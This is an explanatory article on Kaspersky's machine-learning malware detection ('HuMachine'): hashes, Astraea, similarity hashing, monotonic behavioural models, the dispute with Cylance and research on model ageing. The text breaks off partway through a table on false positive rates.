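# Eugene Kaspersky on machine learning in malware detection and the "HuMachine" approach

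## How Kaspersky came to automate malware analysis

Eugene Kaspersky is a Russian computer security specialist, a mathematician by education, and the co-founder and chief executive of the security company Kaspersky (formerly Kaspersky Lab). Kaspersky's *Brief Company history* dates the company to June 1997. The company sells protection against malware, which is software written to harm, spy on or extort computer users. It has used machine learning for this since the 2000s, and in 2016 and 2017 it gave the name "HuMachine" to its combination of pooled customer data, trained models and human experts. Nearly everything known about how this came about comes from Eugene Kaspersky's own posts and from company material that also promoted its products. The dates and numbers in these sources do not always agree.

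### Fingerprints and variants

Kaspersky found his first virus, Cascade, on an Olivetti M24 in October 1989. Years later, according to HSE University's *'If You Don't Try, You for Sure Will Not Succeed'*, he told students he had wondered whether running a virus's algorithm backwards would cure an infected file. It did, and colleagues started bringing him their infected machines.

Kaspersky (2020) recalls in *Cyber-yesteryear* that a few new viruses appeared each month. He took each one apart, worked out what it did, classified it and entered the data into his antivirus program by hand. The oldest surviving version, from September 1990, is numbered 34, after the number of viruses it could find. For a while he also added entries to an English company's database for five dollars each.

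Each entry worked like a fingerprint, allowing the program to recognise one piece of malware. The simplest kind in use today is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing any byte of the file changes the hash completely. Two different files almost never share a hash, so hashes hardly ever raise false alarms, but they are easy to evade. Kaspersky's *Machine Learning and Human Expertise* (2019) explains that adding a single byte to the end of the file is enough to stop the antivirus from recognising it. This takes the attacker almost no effort, but someone at the antivirus company then has to produce another fingerprint.

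This mattered little while virus writers were hobbyists. *Auto-Woodpecker's anniversary!* (2025), a first-person post on the company's blog, evidently by Kaspersky himself, describes the malware of 25 years ago as rarer and cleverer than today's, and a pleasure to study. Then criminals found ways to make money from infected computers, for instance by harvesting email addresses and selling them to spammers. According to the post, they mass-produced slightly altered copies of old threats instead of inventing new ones. Five analysts, the people who examine malware and write the detection rules, were then processing about 300 samples (files collected for analysis, whether or not they turn out to be malicious) a week, or about a dozen each per working day.

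### Models, training and false positives

To keep up, the analysts needed rules that each covered many files, and preferably rules that nobody had to write by hand. A model is such a rule. A computer derives it from labelled examples and then applies it to new files. In the first step, called training, a program takes many files marked "malicious" and many marked "harmless" and searches for combinations of traits that separate the two groups. People still choose which traits to measure. A Kaspersky Lab author made this point in the World Economic Forum's *Machine learning* (2016), using a toy model that judged lines of text by their pairs of neighbouring characters. Someone has to guess whether pairs will work better than threes, and then test the guess.

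Kaspersky's *What is HuMachine?* (2017) gives the example of a decision tree, a chain of questions where each answer determines the next question. The first question is whether the file is larger than 100 kilobytes. If it is, the next is whether it is compressed. If it is not compressed, the next is whether the names of its internal sections look like something a person would choose or like nonsense. The chain ends in a verdict of clean or dangerous. Adding a byte to the end of the file usually changes none of these answers, so the altered copy gets the same verdict as the original. According to the company's 2019 paper, one tree replaces about a thousand hash entries.

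A tree of this kind does static detection, which classifies a file by its contents before the file runs. Behavioural detection classifies a program by what it does while running. For example, a small program might only download another file from a malicious link, save it and start it. By the company's count, there are at most ten ways to program the download and five ways to start the downloaded file, so even an author who rewrites the code from scratch has only about fifty combinations to choose from. The drawback is that the program has to be running, and if the model waited for it to finish, the damage would already be done. The model must therefore decide after as few actions as possible.

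Both methods can produce false positives, in which a harmless file is judged malicious, because a rule that applies beyond the files it was derived from will sometimes match harmless ones. For example, an accounting program might be blocked because its installer uses the same compression as a well-known Trojan. Training can also go wrong in a less visible way. In his September 2016 post *Laziness, Cybersecurity, and Machine Learning*, Kaspersky describes a model trained to recognise cows from photographs. It failed on more complicated pictures because it had learned to identify the green field the cows were standing in. A malware model that has learned some incidental trait of its training files can likewise miss real threats and block harmless programs.

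### From the sorting robot to the cloud

Kaspersky begins his account of automation in the early 2000s, when he wrote a program he calls a robot. It examined incoming samples and sorted each into the right folder of the company's malware collection, a job he had previously done by hand. The robot followed precise instructions and could not learn from examples. Kaspersky makes the same distinction when he writes that precise instructions are no longer enough.

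In *Darwinism in IT Security*, a post of May 2016, Kaspersky says that security systems have used machine learning since the early 2000s. The more detailed record for his own company points to 2005. According to the anniversary post, he gathered colleagues on 22 February of that year to plan a system they named Auto-Woodpecker, after the office nickname for analysts, who pecked away at viruses all day. Crawlers collected files from websites, email traps and network sensors. The system unpacked each file, ran it in a sealed-off environment to observe its behaviour, scanned and classified it, and added the result to the antivirus databases. An automatic classifier built on machine-learning principles did the hard part, which was telling a new threat from a variation on a known one. The first version went into service a few months later. It made mistakes at first, but soon handled the whole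 incoming stream and left 2–5% of suspicious files for people to review.

*What is HuMachine?* describes a similar progression without naming the system. An early program compared each new file with the entire collection and showed analysts the closest match, but they still had to decide what the resemblance meant. Decision trees came later and produced verdicts automatically. This looks like the bigger step, because a mistake in the model could then reach a customer without an analyst having seen the file.

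The company used machine learning in its own laboratory before adding it to products. In his September 2016 account, Kaspersky lists the early internal uses: picking out the important items on an analyst's screen, grouping similar objects, and deciding which of millions of web addresses the crawlers should visit first and how intensively. By the mid-2000s, he writes, the company had begun to put machine learning into its products, where its later uses included sorting spam, recognising phishing sites and filtering content for parents. If Auto-Woodpecker really was the first such system, the period of purely internal use must have been short. In 2007 the company set up the Detection Methods Analysis Group to work specifically on its machine-learning systems. Ten years later the group's head was an experienced virus analyst and all its other members were pure data scientists.

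The company then launched Kaspersky Security Network (KSN), a cloud service that collects data from consenting customers' devices and returns verdicts on files and web addresses. Eugene Kaspersky wrote in September 2016 that the company had created it "10 years ago", which would mean 2006, but the company's publications from the time give a later date. Kaspersky's (2008) malware statistics for July of that year introduce KSN as a new technology in the 2009 line of home products and use its data for the first time, and Kaspersky's *Monthly Malware Statistics for August 2008* (2008) places it in its second month of compiling data. The products went on sale on 1 July 2008, according to Comms Business' *Kaspersky reports that Trojans accounted for 76% of all malicious programs*. Customers had therefore been using KSN for eight years when he wrote the post, though he may have been counting from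 the start of development. The discrepancy is small, but the earlier date makes the company look better, because the post argues that whoever started earliest has the best technology.

### The scale argument

Kaspersky's main reason for automating malware analysis is that the volume of malware grew much faster than the number of analysts. In *The Artificial 'Artificial Intelligence' Bubble and the Future of Cybersecurity*, also from September 2016, he writes that the company analysed about 300 pieces of malware a day at the start of the century and about 300,000 by 2016, while the number of analysts grew fourfold. That works out to 250 times as much malware per analyst, and he credits machine learning with closing the gap.

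The later figure fits the company's other counts. *Finding the Needle in the Haystack* (Kaspersky, 2012) gave 70,000 new samples a day for 2011, 125,000 for May 2012 and 200,000 for November 2012, and a company press release (Kaspersky, 2016) reported 323,000 for 2016. The starting figure is less certain. The anniversary post also gives 300 samples, but per week, and for the years just before Auto-Woodpecker. If the weekly figure is right, the daily load was about 43 samples, the rise was roughly 7,000-fold, and each analyst's share grew by a factor of 1,750. His conclusion holds either way, because at the old pace of 60 samples per analyst per week, the 2016 volume would have required about 38,000 analysts.

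Kaspersky concludes slightly more from the arithmetic than it supports. It shows a need for automation, but not for machine learning, since his sorting robot automated work without learning anything. The case for machine learning is that attackers keep changing their files, and retraining a model on fresh examples is quicker than having people rewrite the rules. These variants also inflate the count. If most of the 300,000 daily files are lightly altered copies, the number of programs an analyst would have to understand has grown far less than a thousandfold.

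The daily volume of malicious files more than quadrupled between 2011 and 2016, but grew by only about 55% over the next nine years. The company's systems found an average of 500,000 a day in the year to October 2025, 7% more than the year before, according to *The number of the year* (2025). The comparison with 2016 is rough, because the 2016 figure leaves out new files that the products caught automatically on customers' own devices, while the 2025 figure is based on KSN statistics. Eugene Kaspersky cited the 500,000 figure in a November 2026 column for the Russian magazine *Expert*, *Как Евгений Касперский оценивает угрозы от ИИ-агентов*, where he wrote that nobody could process so many files without automation.

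### What the 99.9% counts

In 2016 Kaspersky repeatedly said that machines handled 99.9% of the work, but he described that work differently each time. In May he said that machine-learning robots found 99.9% of the "new malware we detect". In his September post on the AI bubble, he credited "automated systems", which could include fixed rules, with 99.9% of the attacks the company detects. *Laziness, Cybersecurity, and Machine Learning* applied the figure to the cyberthreats the company analyses. Detecting a file and analysing it are different jobs, and a single attack may involve many files.

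Taken as a share of files, the number does fit his scale argument. One tenth of a percent of 300,000 is 300 a day, which is how many he says analysts were handling at the start of the century. But other company figures differ, and he told the HSE students 99%. The 2019 paper follows 10,000 new samples through the system: trees, hashes and similar records catch 9,900, behavioural detection catches 65, the laboratory's automatic comparison with known malware catches 32, and three go to an analyst, so 99.97% are handled automatically. On 300,000 files a day, 99% automation leaves people with 3,000 files, 99.9% leaves 300 and 99.97% leaves 90.

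The 2016 press release allows a partial check of the 99.9% figure. Astraea, the machine-learning system inside KSN that combines reports about an object into a risk score, had added more than 200 million of the billion malicious objects then in the company's cloud database. Other internal systems or experts had added the rest. Astraea's share of newly added malware rose from 7.53% in 2012 to 40.5% in December 2016. This does not contradict the 99.9% figure, since the other systems may be just as automatic, but the company did not say how many objects those systems added and how many the experts did.

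A larger limitation is that every version of the claim is a share of what the company caught or examined. Suppose 10,000 malicious files reach customers and the products detect 9,000 of them, 8,991 by machine. Machines have then made 99.9% of the detections, but 1,000 files have got through. The percentage could have been the same if only ten had got through. Undetected attacks are common enough to matter. More than half of the high-severity incidents in organisations in 2025 went unnoticed for over 90 days, by the company's own account in CNews (2026), *«Лаборатория Касперского»*. That figure does not measure how often Kaspersky's products fail, but the 99.9% would not reveal such cases. Counting by files also gives a throwaway variant the same weight as a state spying tool, and Kaspersky says that his people still investigate the most complex attacks by hand.

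### The name

The word "humachine" appears in both of the September 2016 posts. One uses it in a closing remark that human experts in data and cyberthreats create machine learning, and that you can't have one without the other. In the other post, on the AI bubble, Kaspersky attributed "humachine intelligence" to a theory that the American futurist Ray Kurzweil put forward in 1999, in which man and machine would merge, combining human intelligence with the computing power of supercomputers. Kaspersky thought this merging was already under way, and that it was both the most likely and the most beneficial path for mankind.

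In August 2017, the company published a definition that dropped the cybernetic organism and described HuMachine Intelligence as a fusion of "big data, machine learning, and our analysts' expertise". Big data covered the company's collection of malicious objects, the constant supply from KSN, and the tools that sort both. Machine learning covered the static and behavioural models. Expertise meant that of the researchers who train the systems, investigate the most complicated attacks, and take over when the software cannot reach a clear verdict or classifies a file as malicious but cannot match it to a known family. In that last case, the system sends the analyst on duty a warning with everything it has recorded about the file, and the analyst decides.

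## How cloud data, trained models and analysts work together

One of the company's examples of a suspicious file is called "revised invoice and packing list.docx.exe" and comes inside a zip archive. The name makes it look like a Word document, but the ".exe" extension shows that it is a program. If a customer unpacks it and it matches no fingerprint in the antivirus database, it goes through a series of automatic checks. An analyst sees it only if none of these checks determines whether the file is malicious.

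The detailed accounts of these checks are several years old. The company published its definition of HuMachine in 2017, its researchers released two technical papers in 2018, the paper on machine learning and human expertise followed in 2019, and the fullest description, Kaspersky's *Machine Learning for Malware Detection*, dates from 2021. Newer material suggests that the design has changed little. An overview of the company's AI teams (Kaspersky, 2024) refers readers to the 2021 white paper, and *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*, an undated page on the company's website, describes the same methods.

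### Reports from customers' devices

Customers who have agreed to share data with KSN can opt out at any time in the product's settings, according to Kaspersky's *Cloud threat intel*. For the fake invoice, the customer's product would report the file's hash, its name, the archive it came in and the folder it ran from. It would also report that the file has no digital signature to identify its publisher.

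Astraea merges such reports from all over the world into one record per file. According to Kaspersky's *Big Data Analysis with Astraea Technology*, the record can include when the file first appeared anywhere, which web addresses it came from, which programs started it, and how widely it has spread. Astraea then checks the record against a list of indicators, such as whether the file has a double extension, like the invoice, whether its name is one letter away from that of a trusted system file ("svcnost.exe" for "svchost.exe"), and whether a program already known to be malicious downloaded it.

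Each indicator has a weight, and together they produce a risk score. An unsigned file in a temporary folder is not unusual, but one that also has a double extension and came from a malicious downloader is very probably malware. Kaspersky (2012) wrote in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack* that there were several hundred indicators and that analysts regularly adjusted the weights. Websites are also rated, and a site's bad record counts against any file that comes from it. Once the score crosses a threshold, Astraea marks the file as malicious and KSN passes the verdict to all users. If there is too little information, Astraea recalculates the score when more arrives.

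Astraea can reach a verdict without the file's contents, so adding a byte to the file does not help an attacker much if the name, folder and source stay the same. It is weaker early on, when a file has reached only one customer and there is little data about it. If every victim gets a separate copy, the data on each copy stays limited. Kaspersky has given different figures for speed. In 2012 he gave the reaction time to new threats as 40 seconds, but his September 2016 post on laziness and machine learning gave an average of ten minutes from suspicious behaviour on a device to an update, with 40 seconds as the record.

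Kaspersky wrote in November 2012 that Astraea had been in service since 2010, but his 2016 post dates its start to 2009 and the company's web page dates it to 2012. The November 2012 post was written closest to the event. The web page's date may be the first year of the company's statistics on Astraea's share of new detections.

By the end of 2016 that share had reached 40.5%, which would be about 131,000 files a day at that year's volume. In December 2017, however, Kaspersky (2017) reported that Astraea identified about 20,000 of the 360,000 dangerous files detected each day, or less than 6%. The two figures may count different things, since Kaspersky's 2016 press release was about additions to the cloud database. The company did not explain the difference, so neither percentage is a reliable measure of how much of the detection work Astraea does.

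### Similarity hashing

Astraea uses the circumstances in which a file appears, while other checks examine the file itself. The first of these must be fast and recognise altered copies, which a cryptographic hash cannot do. A similarity hash is a code designed to be the same for similar files. Kaspersky's 2019 paper illustrates this with two files, each described by ten numbers.

| | First five numbers | Last five numbers |
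|---|---|---|
| File A | 31, 83, 98, 86, 183 | 79, 67, 153, 77, 67 |
| File B | 27, 89, 93, 81, 190 | 71, 67, 161, 75, 69 |
| Average for A | 96.2 | 88.6 |
| Average for B | 96.0 | 88.6 |

Nine of the ten numbers differ, so the files' cryptographic hashes would have nothing in common. The company first divides every number by ten and drops the remainder. Seven of the ten results then match, but a database lookup needs an exact match. It then averages each half and drops the decimals, which gives 96 and 88 for both files. One database entry can cover A, B and any other variant with the same two averages.

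However, unrelated files can also match. A harmless file described by five 96s followed by five 88s would get the same code as A and B. The hard part is choosing measurements that barely change within a malware family but still separate it from clean files.

The company's engineers do this by training a program on many pairs of files, each marked "similar" or "not similar". The program adjusts the calculation so that, as often as possible, similar files get the same code and dissimilar files get different ones. The engineers train several versions. One might be sensitive mainly to the structure of the file and another to the text inside it, because a malware family that disguises its structure may still contain the same web addresses.

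Similarity hashes also suit the cloud because a customer's product can calculate the hash itself and look it up in both a local database and KSN, sending very little data. Decision trees need many measurements of the file, and sending them all for every file would create a lot of traffic. The company makes an exception for Android phones, which lack the power to run its large tree models. On these phones, the product sends a description of the app, including the permissions it requests, and the trees run in the cloud.

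### The two-stage check

Similarity hashing is the first stage of a two-stage check on a customer's computer. The product calculates a file's similarity hash from measurements it can take quickly. Files with the same hash form a bucket, and the company already knows which files from its training collection fell into each bucket.

If the bucket holds only malware, the product blocks the file. If it holds only clean files, the file passes this check. If it holds both, the product moves to the second stage, where it takes slower, more detailed measurements and passes them to a model trained for that bucket. The model is usually a set of decision trees whose answers the product combines. Malanov's 2018 slides, *Kaspersky Non-Signature detection techniques*, give sample questions: whether the file is larger than one megabyte, whether it has more than ten sections, and whether its entropy is above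 0.8. Entropy measures how random the bytes look and is high in compressed or encrypted files.

Engineers train each bucket's model on the malware in that bucket and the clean files from all buckets. Each model therefore has to recognise only a narrow range of malware and is trained on as many clean files as the company can supply, which keeps false positives down. Mistakes are also easier to fix, because engineers can withdraw and retrain one bucket's model without changing the others.

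Some mixed buckets contain so many popular clean programs that the company does not train a model for them, since a single error could block software on a huge number of computers. It relies on other detection methods for those files. An attacker who knew the buckets would want their malware to fall into one of these or, better still, into one that holds only clean files, which the product does not examine further. In either case, the malware would probably start running.

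### Why harmless activity cannot lower the score

The last automatic check on the customer's computer is behavioural detection, which applies to running programs. Before that, the product can run a file in an emulator, an imitation of a computer, and record what it does. Malware can evade the emulator by waiting a long time before acting or by asking for system details that the emulator cannot supply. Behavioural detection avoids this problem by recording events in the real operating system.

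The record is a log in which each line has an event, such as "modify file", and one or more arguments, such as the file's name. In *Semantic embeddings for program behavior patterns*, Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2018), all then at Kaspersky, worked out how to turn such a log into numbers. They link each event type to every argument it occurs with and ignore the order of the lines, so malware gains nothing by shuffling its actions. They then group event types that share arguments into patterns. If a program creates, modifies and deletes both "list.rtf" and "doc1.rtf", those three events and two names form one pattern. They also split names into pieces, because a file called "C:\Windows\374683.ini" may occur only once in the collection, while "Windows" and "ini" are common.

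A neural network, a model built from layers of simple weighted sums, then turns the patterns into a suspicion score. An ordinary network can learn to lower the score for some behaviour. For example, a toy model might add 3 points if a program sets itself to start with the computer, subtract 2 if it launches a program from a standard folder, and flag anything that scores 2 or more. A Trojan that only sets itself to start with the computer scores 3 and is detected. If its author also makes it launch a program from a standard folder, the score drops to 1 and the model misses it.

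In a follow-up paper, Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2018), in *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, removed this way out by making every step monotonic, meaning that its output can never fall when its input rises. There are three parts to this:

- **Patterns.** They redefined patterns so that a new line in the log can add patterns or extend existing ones but never remove any.
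- **Pooling.** The network converts each pattern into a list of 300 numbers and keeps the highest value in each position. A new pattern can raise a maximum but cannot lower it. With averages, malware could dilute one suspicious pattern with a hundred dull ones.
- **Weights.** Each unit in the network calculates f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are its inputs, the w's are weights and b is a constant. If no weight is negative, raising an input cannot lower the sum. If f never falls as the sum rises, the unit's output cannot fall either, and the same holds for the next layer, all the way to the final score.

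In the toy model, the weight for launching a standard program could be no lower than zero, and the Trojan would still score 3.

The researchers trained their models on 2.9 million programs and tested them on 1.2 million others. They measured how often a randomly chosen malicious program scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On complete logs, the figure was 99.9998% for the ordinary network and 99.38% for the best monotonic one. The monotonic network was much worse, with about 6,200 wrongly ordered pairs in a million compared with about two. But a product has to judge a program before its log is complete. When the researchers scored programs line by line and used each program's highest score, the monotonic result stayed the same and the ordinary network fell to 51%, little better than chance.

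The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ordinary network, which was trained only on complete logs and could flag a harmless program because of one brief spike. The researchers also tested it line by line on only 1,000 logs. Still, the problem they identified is real, and Microsoft has added monotonic models to its own antivirus to make the antivirus harder to evade.

In one example, ransomware opened files one after another, altered them and changed their extensions. The method's score rose steadily but crossed the threshold only after about 350 events. Stopping the program at that point would save the remaining files, but recovering those already encrypted would depend on the product's ability to reverse the program's actions.

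In its 2019 paper, the company overstated its case by calling behavioural detection "impossible to fool". The mathematics guarantees that extra activity will not lower the score, but not that the score will ever reach the threshold. Malware could still evade detection by doing less, acting more slowly, or using a method that the log does not record. Harmless programs' scores cannot fall either, so a backup program that reads and renames thousands of files could move steadily closer to the threshold. According to the white paper, a steadily rising score makes it easy to see which events caused a false alarm, so that engineers can correct it.

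### Grouping files and shrinking models in the laboratory

Hundreds of thousands of files also reach the company's laboratory each day. The laboratory runs the same kinds of checks with more computing power, but some files still get no verdict. Clustering reduces the number that people have to examine. The software measures both judged and unjudged files in several ways and groups similar ones together.

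If the known files in a group are all malware, the unknown ones probably are too, and the same reasoning applies to clean files. Before the software labels an unknown file, another algorithm checks how closely the file resembles the known ones. This sometimes works even when a group contains both malware and clean files. Analysts mainly get the groups with no known files and the mixed groups that the software could not sort out. Once an analyst has judged one file in a new group, the software can compare the others with it, so a wrong label could spread through the group.

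The laboratory's best models are too slow for customers' computers. Some of them need a detailed log of everything a file did in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running suspicious programs. The company uses distillation to pass on part of what these models have learned. Engineers train a heavy model on labelled files, using all the slow measurements, and then use it to label a large pool of unknown files. They add those files to the training set of a light model that uses only quick measurements, and send the light model to customers. The light model learns to approximate the heavy model's verdicts without using sandbox logs, but it also learns some of the heavy model's mistakes.

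### What the analysts do

The analysts' most visible job is to judge files that the software could not. A new file that resembles nothing in the collection is either a new kind of malware or not malware. Software that looks for recurring sequences of commands cannot determine what the commands are for. An experienced analyst can work out what the program is meant to do and write a detection rule from a single sample, without waiting for similar files to accumulate.

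People also decide what the models measure and which labels they learn from. A recent example, 20 years after Auto-Woodpecker, is a model that detects DLL hijacking, in which an attacker gets a legitimate program to load a malicious library file. Securelist, the company's research site, describes three rounds of labelling. At first the team used the company's existing file verdicts and labelled the rest by hand, marking an event as an attack if the program was legitimate and the library malicious. This model raised too many false alarms, partly because some Windows processes exist mainly to load libraries of all kinds. Kaspersky's *Detecting DLL hijacking* (2025) reports that the experts then refined both the labels and the measurements before adding the model to a product.

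Both people and software correct false positives. The white paper warns that even one false positive per million clean files can have serious consequences, for example if the product removes a driver that Windows needs. Automatic mechanisms switch off faulty detection rules, and analysts review the rules, including those that software wrote. Astraea also checks the analysts' work. If an analyst tries to blacklist a file that is on the list of clean files, an error that Kaspersky's 2012 post attributes to haste or a hangover, Astraea refuses the entry until someone resolves the conflict.

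Advanced attacks take the most expertise per file. There may be only one sample, which is too little to train an ordinary model. An analyst has to find that sample first, but the company can then train what it calls an exemplar network to tell it apart from a large collection of clean files. The trained network can recognise modified versions of the sample.

Kaspersky's 2025 anniversary post describes almost the same division of labour, with experts handling the most complex cases and improving the systems. The automated share is much smaller in the company's managed service, where its staff monitor customers' networks. Kaspersky put it at around 25% of incoming security events in 2026, with analysts still reviewing cases. Those events are alerts about network activity, so the figure is not comparable with shares of files.

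### How many files are left for people

In the company's 2019 illustration, all these checks leave three of every 10,000 new samples for an analyst. Applied to the half a million malicious files a day that Kaspersky counted in 2025, that ratio would leave about 150 a day for people, though this calculation is illustrative and the company has not published such a figure. At the pace of the early 2000s, when each analyst handled about 60 samples a week, this work would require 17 or 18 analysts. That is a manageable number, but these would be the hardest files in the stream and would take longer than the average sample did then.

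The real number could easily be several times higher. The company introduced its breakdown with the words "we might expect", so it is an estimate. The ratio also depends on the daily count including the easy catches. If the 2025 count leaves them out, as the 2016 count did, a larger share of the counted files would need a person. All 10,000 samples in the illustration are malware, but analysts also have to spend time on strange files that prove to be harmless.

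## Whether a trained model can do without the cloud and analysts

Around 2016, several newer security companies were selling "next-generation" antivirus, which was much simpler than Kaspersky's system. They trained a model in advance and installed it on the customer's computer, where it ran with few updates, needing no cloud service. Cylance, an American company that BlackBerry later bought, made some of the boldest claims for these products. Eugene Kaspersky attacked the whole idea in his 2016 posts, mostly without naming anyone.

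### Cylance's case

With ordinary malware protection, a new malicious file reaches somebody's computer, and the security company works out that it is malicious and then protects everyone else. Cylance wanted to protect that first victim as well. Its model was supposed to recognise malware that nobody had seen before, because new malicious programs share many small traits with old ones.

Scheferman (2017), in *AI's Unique Ability to Stop Tomorrow's Threats, Today*, described how Cylance, his employer, built its model. The company processed more than a billion files, examined millions of traits in each and used over 40,000 processor cores rented from Amazon. It then shrank the model so that an ordinary laptop could judge a file in under 50 milliseconds without a connection. He doubted that people could compete, writing that analysts who study malware all day consider perhaps a few thousand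 traits and that "our human brains are simply inadequate" for the amount of data involved.

Cylance's *Intended Cybersecurity Consequences* (2017) promised protection that used less than 1% of the processor and 40–50 megabytes of memory, and that needed neither signatures nor "human knowledge transfer". Its example was Cerber, a ransomware operation that produced a new version of its file every 15 seconds. Kaspersky's average reaction time in 2016 was ten minutes, long enough for 40 new versions. A good similarity hash might cover all 40, but Kaspersky would still have to see one of them first.

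Some customers cannot use a cloud service. Dell (2017) built Cylance's technology into a product for organisations that keep their computers off the internet for security, including government and defence bodies. An offline model also works without sending customers' data anywhere, although Cylance's own posts promoted speed and convenience instead.

The best evidence for Cylance is the *Predictive Malware Response Test* (2018) by SE Labs, a British testing company. SE Labs took a Cylance model from May 2015, kept it offline and exposed it to 45 threats that had appeared 11 to 33 months after the model was built. The model stopped 43 of them, including all five versions of WannaCry, the ransomware that infected some 300,000 machines in May 2017. Three later models gave similar results. Cylance paid for the test and chose the models, but SE Labs confirmed the models' dates from their digital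 signatures, so Cylance could not have trained the 2015 model on these threats.

The sample is a bigger weakness than the sponsorship. SE Labs used five versions each of nine well-known families, and Petya, NotPetya and GoldenEye are related, so the test was closer to seven or eight separate trials than to 45. Cylance (2018) nevertheless concluded that customers could neglect updates "for over two years" and still have protection from all the families tested. SE Labs wrote more cautiously that regular updates "are not always needed" and expected Cylance to keep training new models.

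### Kaspersky's objections

Kaspersky argued in his September 2016 post on laziness that an isolated model slows down the customer's computer, goes out of date without fresh examples, and gives attackers a complete copy of the protection to study. He also opposed moving everything to the cloud, because a computer that lost its connection would have no protection, and recommended a mixture of local and cloud protection. In May he had called machine learning necessary for security but insufficient on its own.

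Kaspersky had an interest in this answer, because companies like Cylance were competing for his customers and the remedy he offered was his own company's KSN. His complaint about speed also looks weak if Cylance's figures are right, especially since his own products run decision trees on customers' computers.

A better argument in the same post is that attackers had not yet bothered with the isolated products, because too few people used them. If so, good results against malware in circulation would prove little. This applies to the SE Labs test, since the people who wrote WannaCry and Cerber probably gave little thought to Cylance.

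Another objection concerned rare malware. In Securelist's *Five myths about machine learning in cybersecurity*, the company's analyst Alexey Malanov argued that a model learns well from a family such as the ransomware Shade, which had 30,000 variants, but cannot generalise from one or two samples. He recommended hashes for those cases and for targeted attacks that use a single file made for one victim. A reader commented that this was ridiculous, because a hash of the file comes too late to help the only victim. The reader added that a model can generalise across families and does not need many samples of each.

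The reader was right about the hash. Kaspersky's own exemplar networks, which learn from a single malicious sample, also undercut Malanov's claim about generalising. His remaining argument is that somebody has to find the sample. Eugene Kaspersky pointed out that sellers of isolated products had never uncovered a spying operation like Duqu, Flame or Equation. That is a fair point about research, but a product can block an attack without its maker investigating who was behind it.

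### How quickly models age

A face-recognition model can stay useful for years because faces stay the same. Malware changes because its authors want to avoid detection, and clean software changes too, as thousands of companies keep releasing new programs. An old model can therefore miss new malware and block new harmless programs.

Kaspersky illustrates this in its 2021 white paper with a graph of a "simple test model" whose detection rate falls over the 11 months after training. The graph shows the direction of the change, but it is a poor guide to how fast a product's detection rate would fall, because the company does not describe the files it used and would not sell such a simple model.

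Independent researchers have found that models age at very different speeds. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, trained a model on files from 52 weeks and tested it on files that first appeared in the next 12. It caught 94.48% of the malware while wrongly flagging 1% of clean files, and they concluded that it resisted ageing over that short period. *FARM* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a detector's performance fell from 99% to 76% within six months.

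Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) studied a longer period in *EXE-Bench*. They trained 30 Windows detectors on about 600,000 files from 2017 or earlier and tested them on 125,921 files dated from January 2019 to April 2022. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The best detector fell from 0.99 on files from its training period to 0.78 on the later ones. MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, also started at 0.99 but fell to 0.52.

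The best detectors' scores fluctuated from one four-month period to the next instead of falling steadily. Some of this may be noise, because Ponte and colleagues had to rely on the dates written inside the files, which malware authors can fake, and some periods had few files. F1 also changes with the proportion of malware in the sample, even if the detector stays equally good. Still, the overall drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model needs no updates for years.

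The winning detector in *EXE-Bench* used decision trees and features chosen by experts, such as which system functions a program imports. Most of the neural networks, which learned from raw bytes, lost more accuracy over time. This supports one part of the HuMachine idea, since human knowledge helped the model stay accurate longer. But Cylance's engineers also chose what to measure, so the result does not distinguish Kaspersky's approach from Cylance's.

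A model's accuracy depends as much on the files it has to recognise as on its age. Joyce and colleagues also collected 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products had detected at first. On the ordinary test files, the model scored a randomly chosen malicious file higher than a randomly chosen clean one 99.69% of the time. For the files that the antivirus products had missed, this fell to 95.42%, so the model ordered about 15 times as many pairs wrongly. It also did worse on malware families absent from its training data.

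These missed files are evidence for both sides. The products that failed to detect them at first included established ones with laboratories and analysts, so employing analysts did not protect the first victims. But when Joyce and colleagues had the files scanned again at least 30 days later, five or more unrelated products recognised each one. A model without updates would not have gained what the companies learned in those weeks.

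Models can be updated without analysts, though. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, ran 400 experiments comparing models that were never retrained, retrained at regular intervals, or retrained only when software detected a change in the incoming files. Models retrained after a detected change were far more accurate than those never retrained and only slightly less accurate than those retrained at regular intervals. They concluded that the whole update process "can easily be fully automated".

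Their software can detect a change without knowing which files are malicious, but retraining needs labelled examples. *Trident* (2026) describes the usual solution, having experts label a selection of new files, as effective but slow and expensive. Joyce and colleagues instead took their labels from antivirus products, whose verdicts rest partly on the companies' analysts. Kaspersky's case for regular updates is therefore strong, but his case for analysts depends on whether anything else can reliably label new kinds of file.

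### Attackers who study the model

In 2019 researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber got Cylance's product to let through most of the known malware they tried. The success rate was about 85% according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), by the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, and 50% in Cylance's own tests. The center judged that even an unskilled attacker could have done it.

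Cylance acknowledged the problem and released a fix three days after the researchers published. It said it had made the product better at detecting manipulated files and had removed the traits that were easiest to manipulate. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, criticised Skylight Cyber for publishing without warning Cylance first. He also reported that the researchers considered the flaw so serious because the product had no second method to check the model's verdict.

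The CERT Coordination Center thought that even after the fix, the model could almost certainly still be manipulated through its remaining traits, and that other companies' models probably had similar weaknesses. It advised developers to keep signatures and hand-written rules alongside machine learning, which is close to what Kaspersky had recommended three years earlier.

The case also weakened the argument that a trained model can do without updates. Cylance sent the fix automatically to products connected to its services, but an offline computer, the kind Cylance had presented as safe, would have kept the flaw until someone updated it by hand. Cylance now described its models as "living models" that need periodic retraining.

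Kaspersky's models were not safe from the same treatment. The company wrote in 2017 that a creative human with enough time to experiment "will always be able to get past" a model, however clever it is, so every part of the model must be open to updates and a person must supervise it. This is easier to believe than the company's 2019 claim that its behavioural detection was "impossible to fool".

### Mistakes in a million clean files

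A detector can catch nearly all malware and still be useless if it blocks too many harmless programs. Suppose a detector scans a million clean files and 100 malicious ones on a company's computers, and catches 95 of the malicious ones. The table shows the results at different false positive rates.

| False positive rate | Clean files wrongly flagged | Malicious files caught | Share of alarms that are false |
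|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 95 | 99% |
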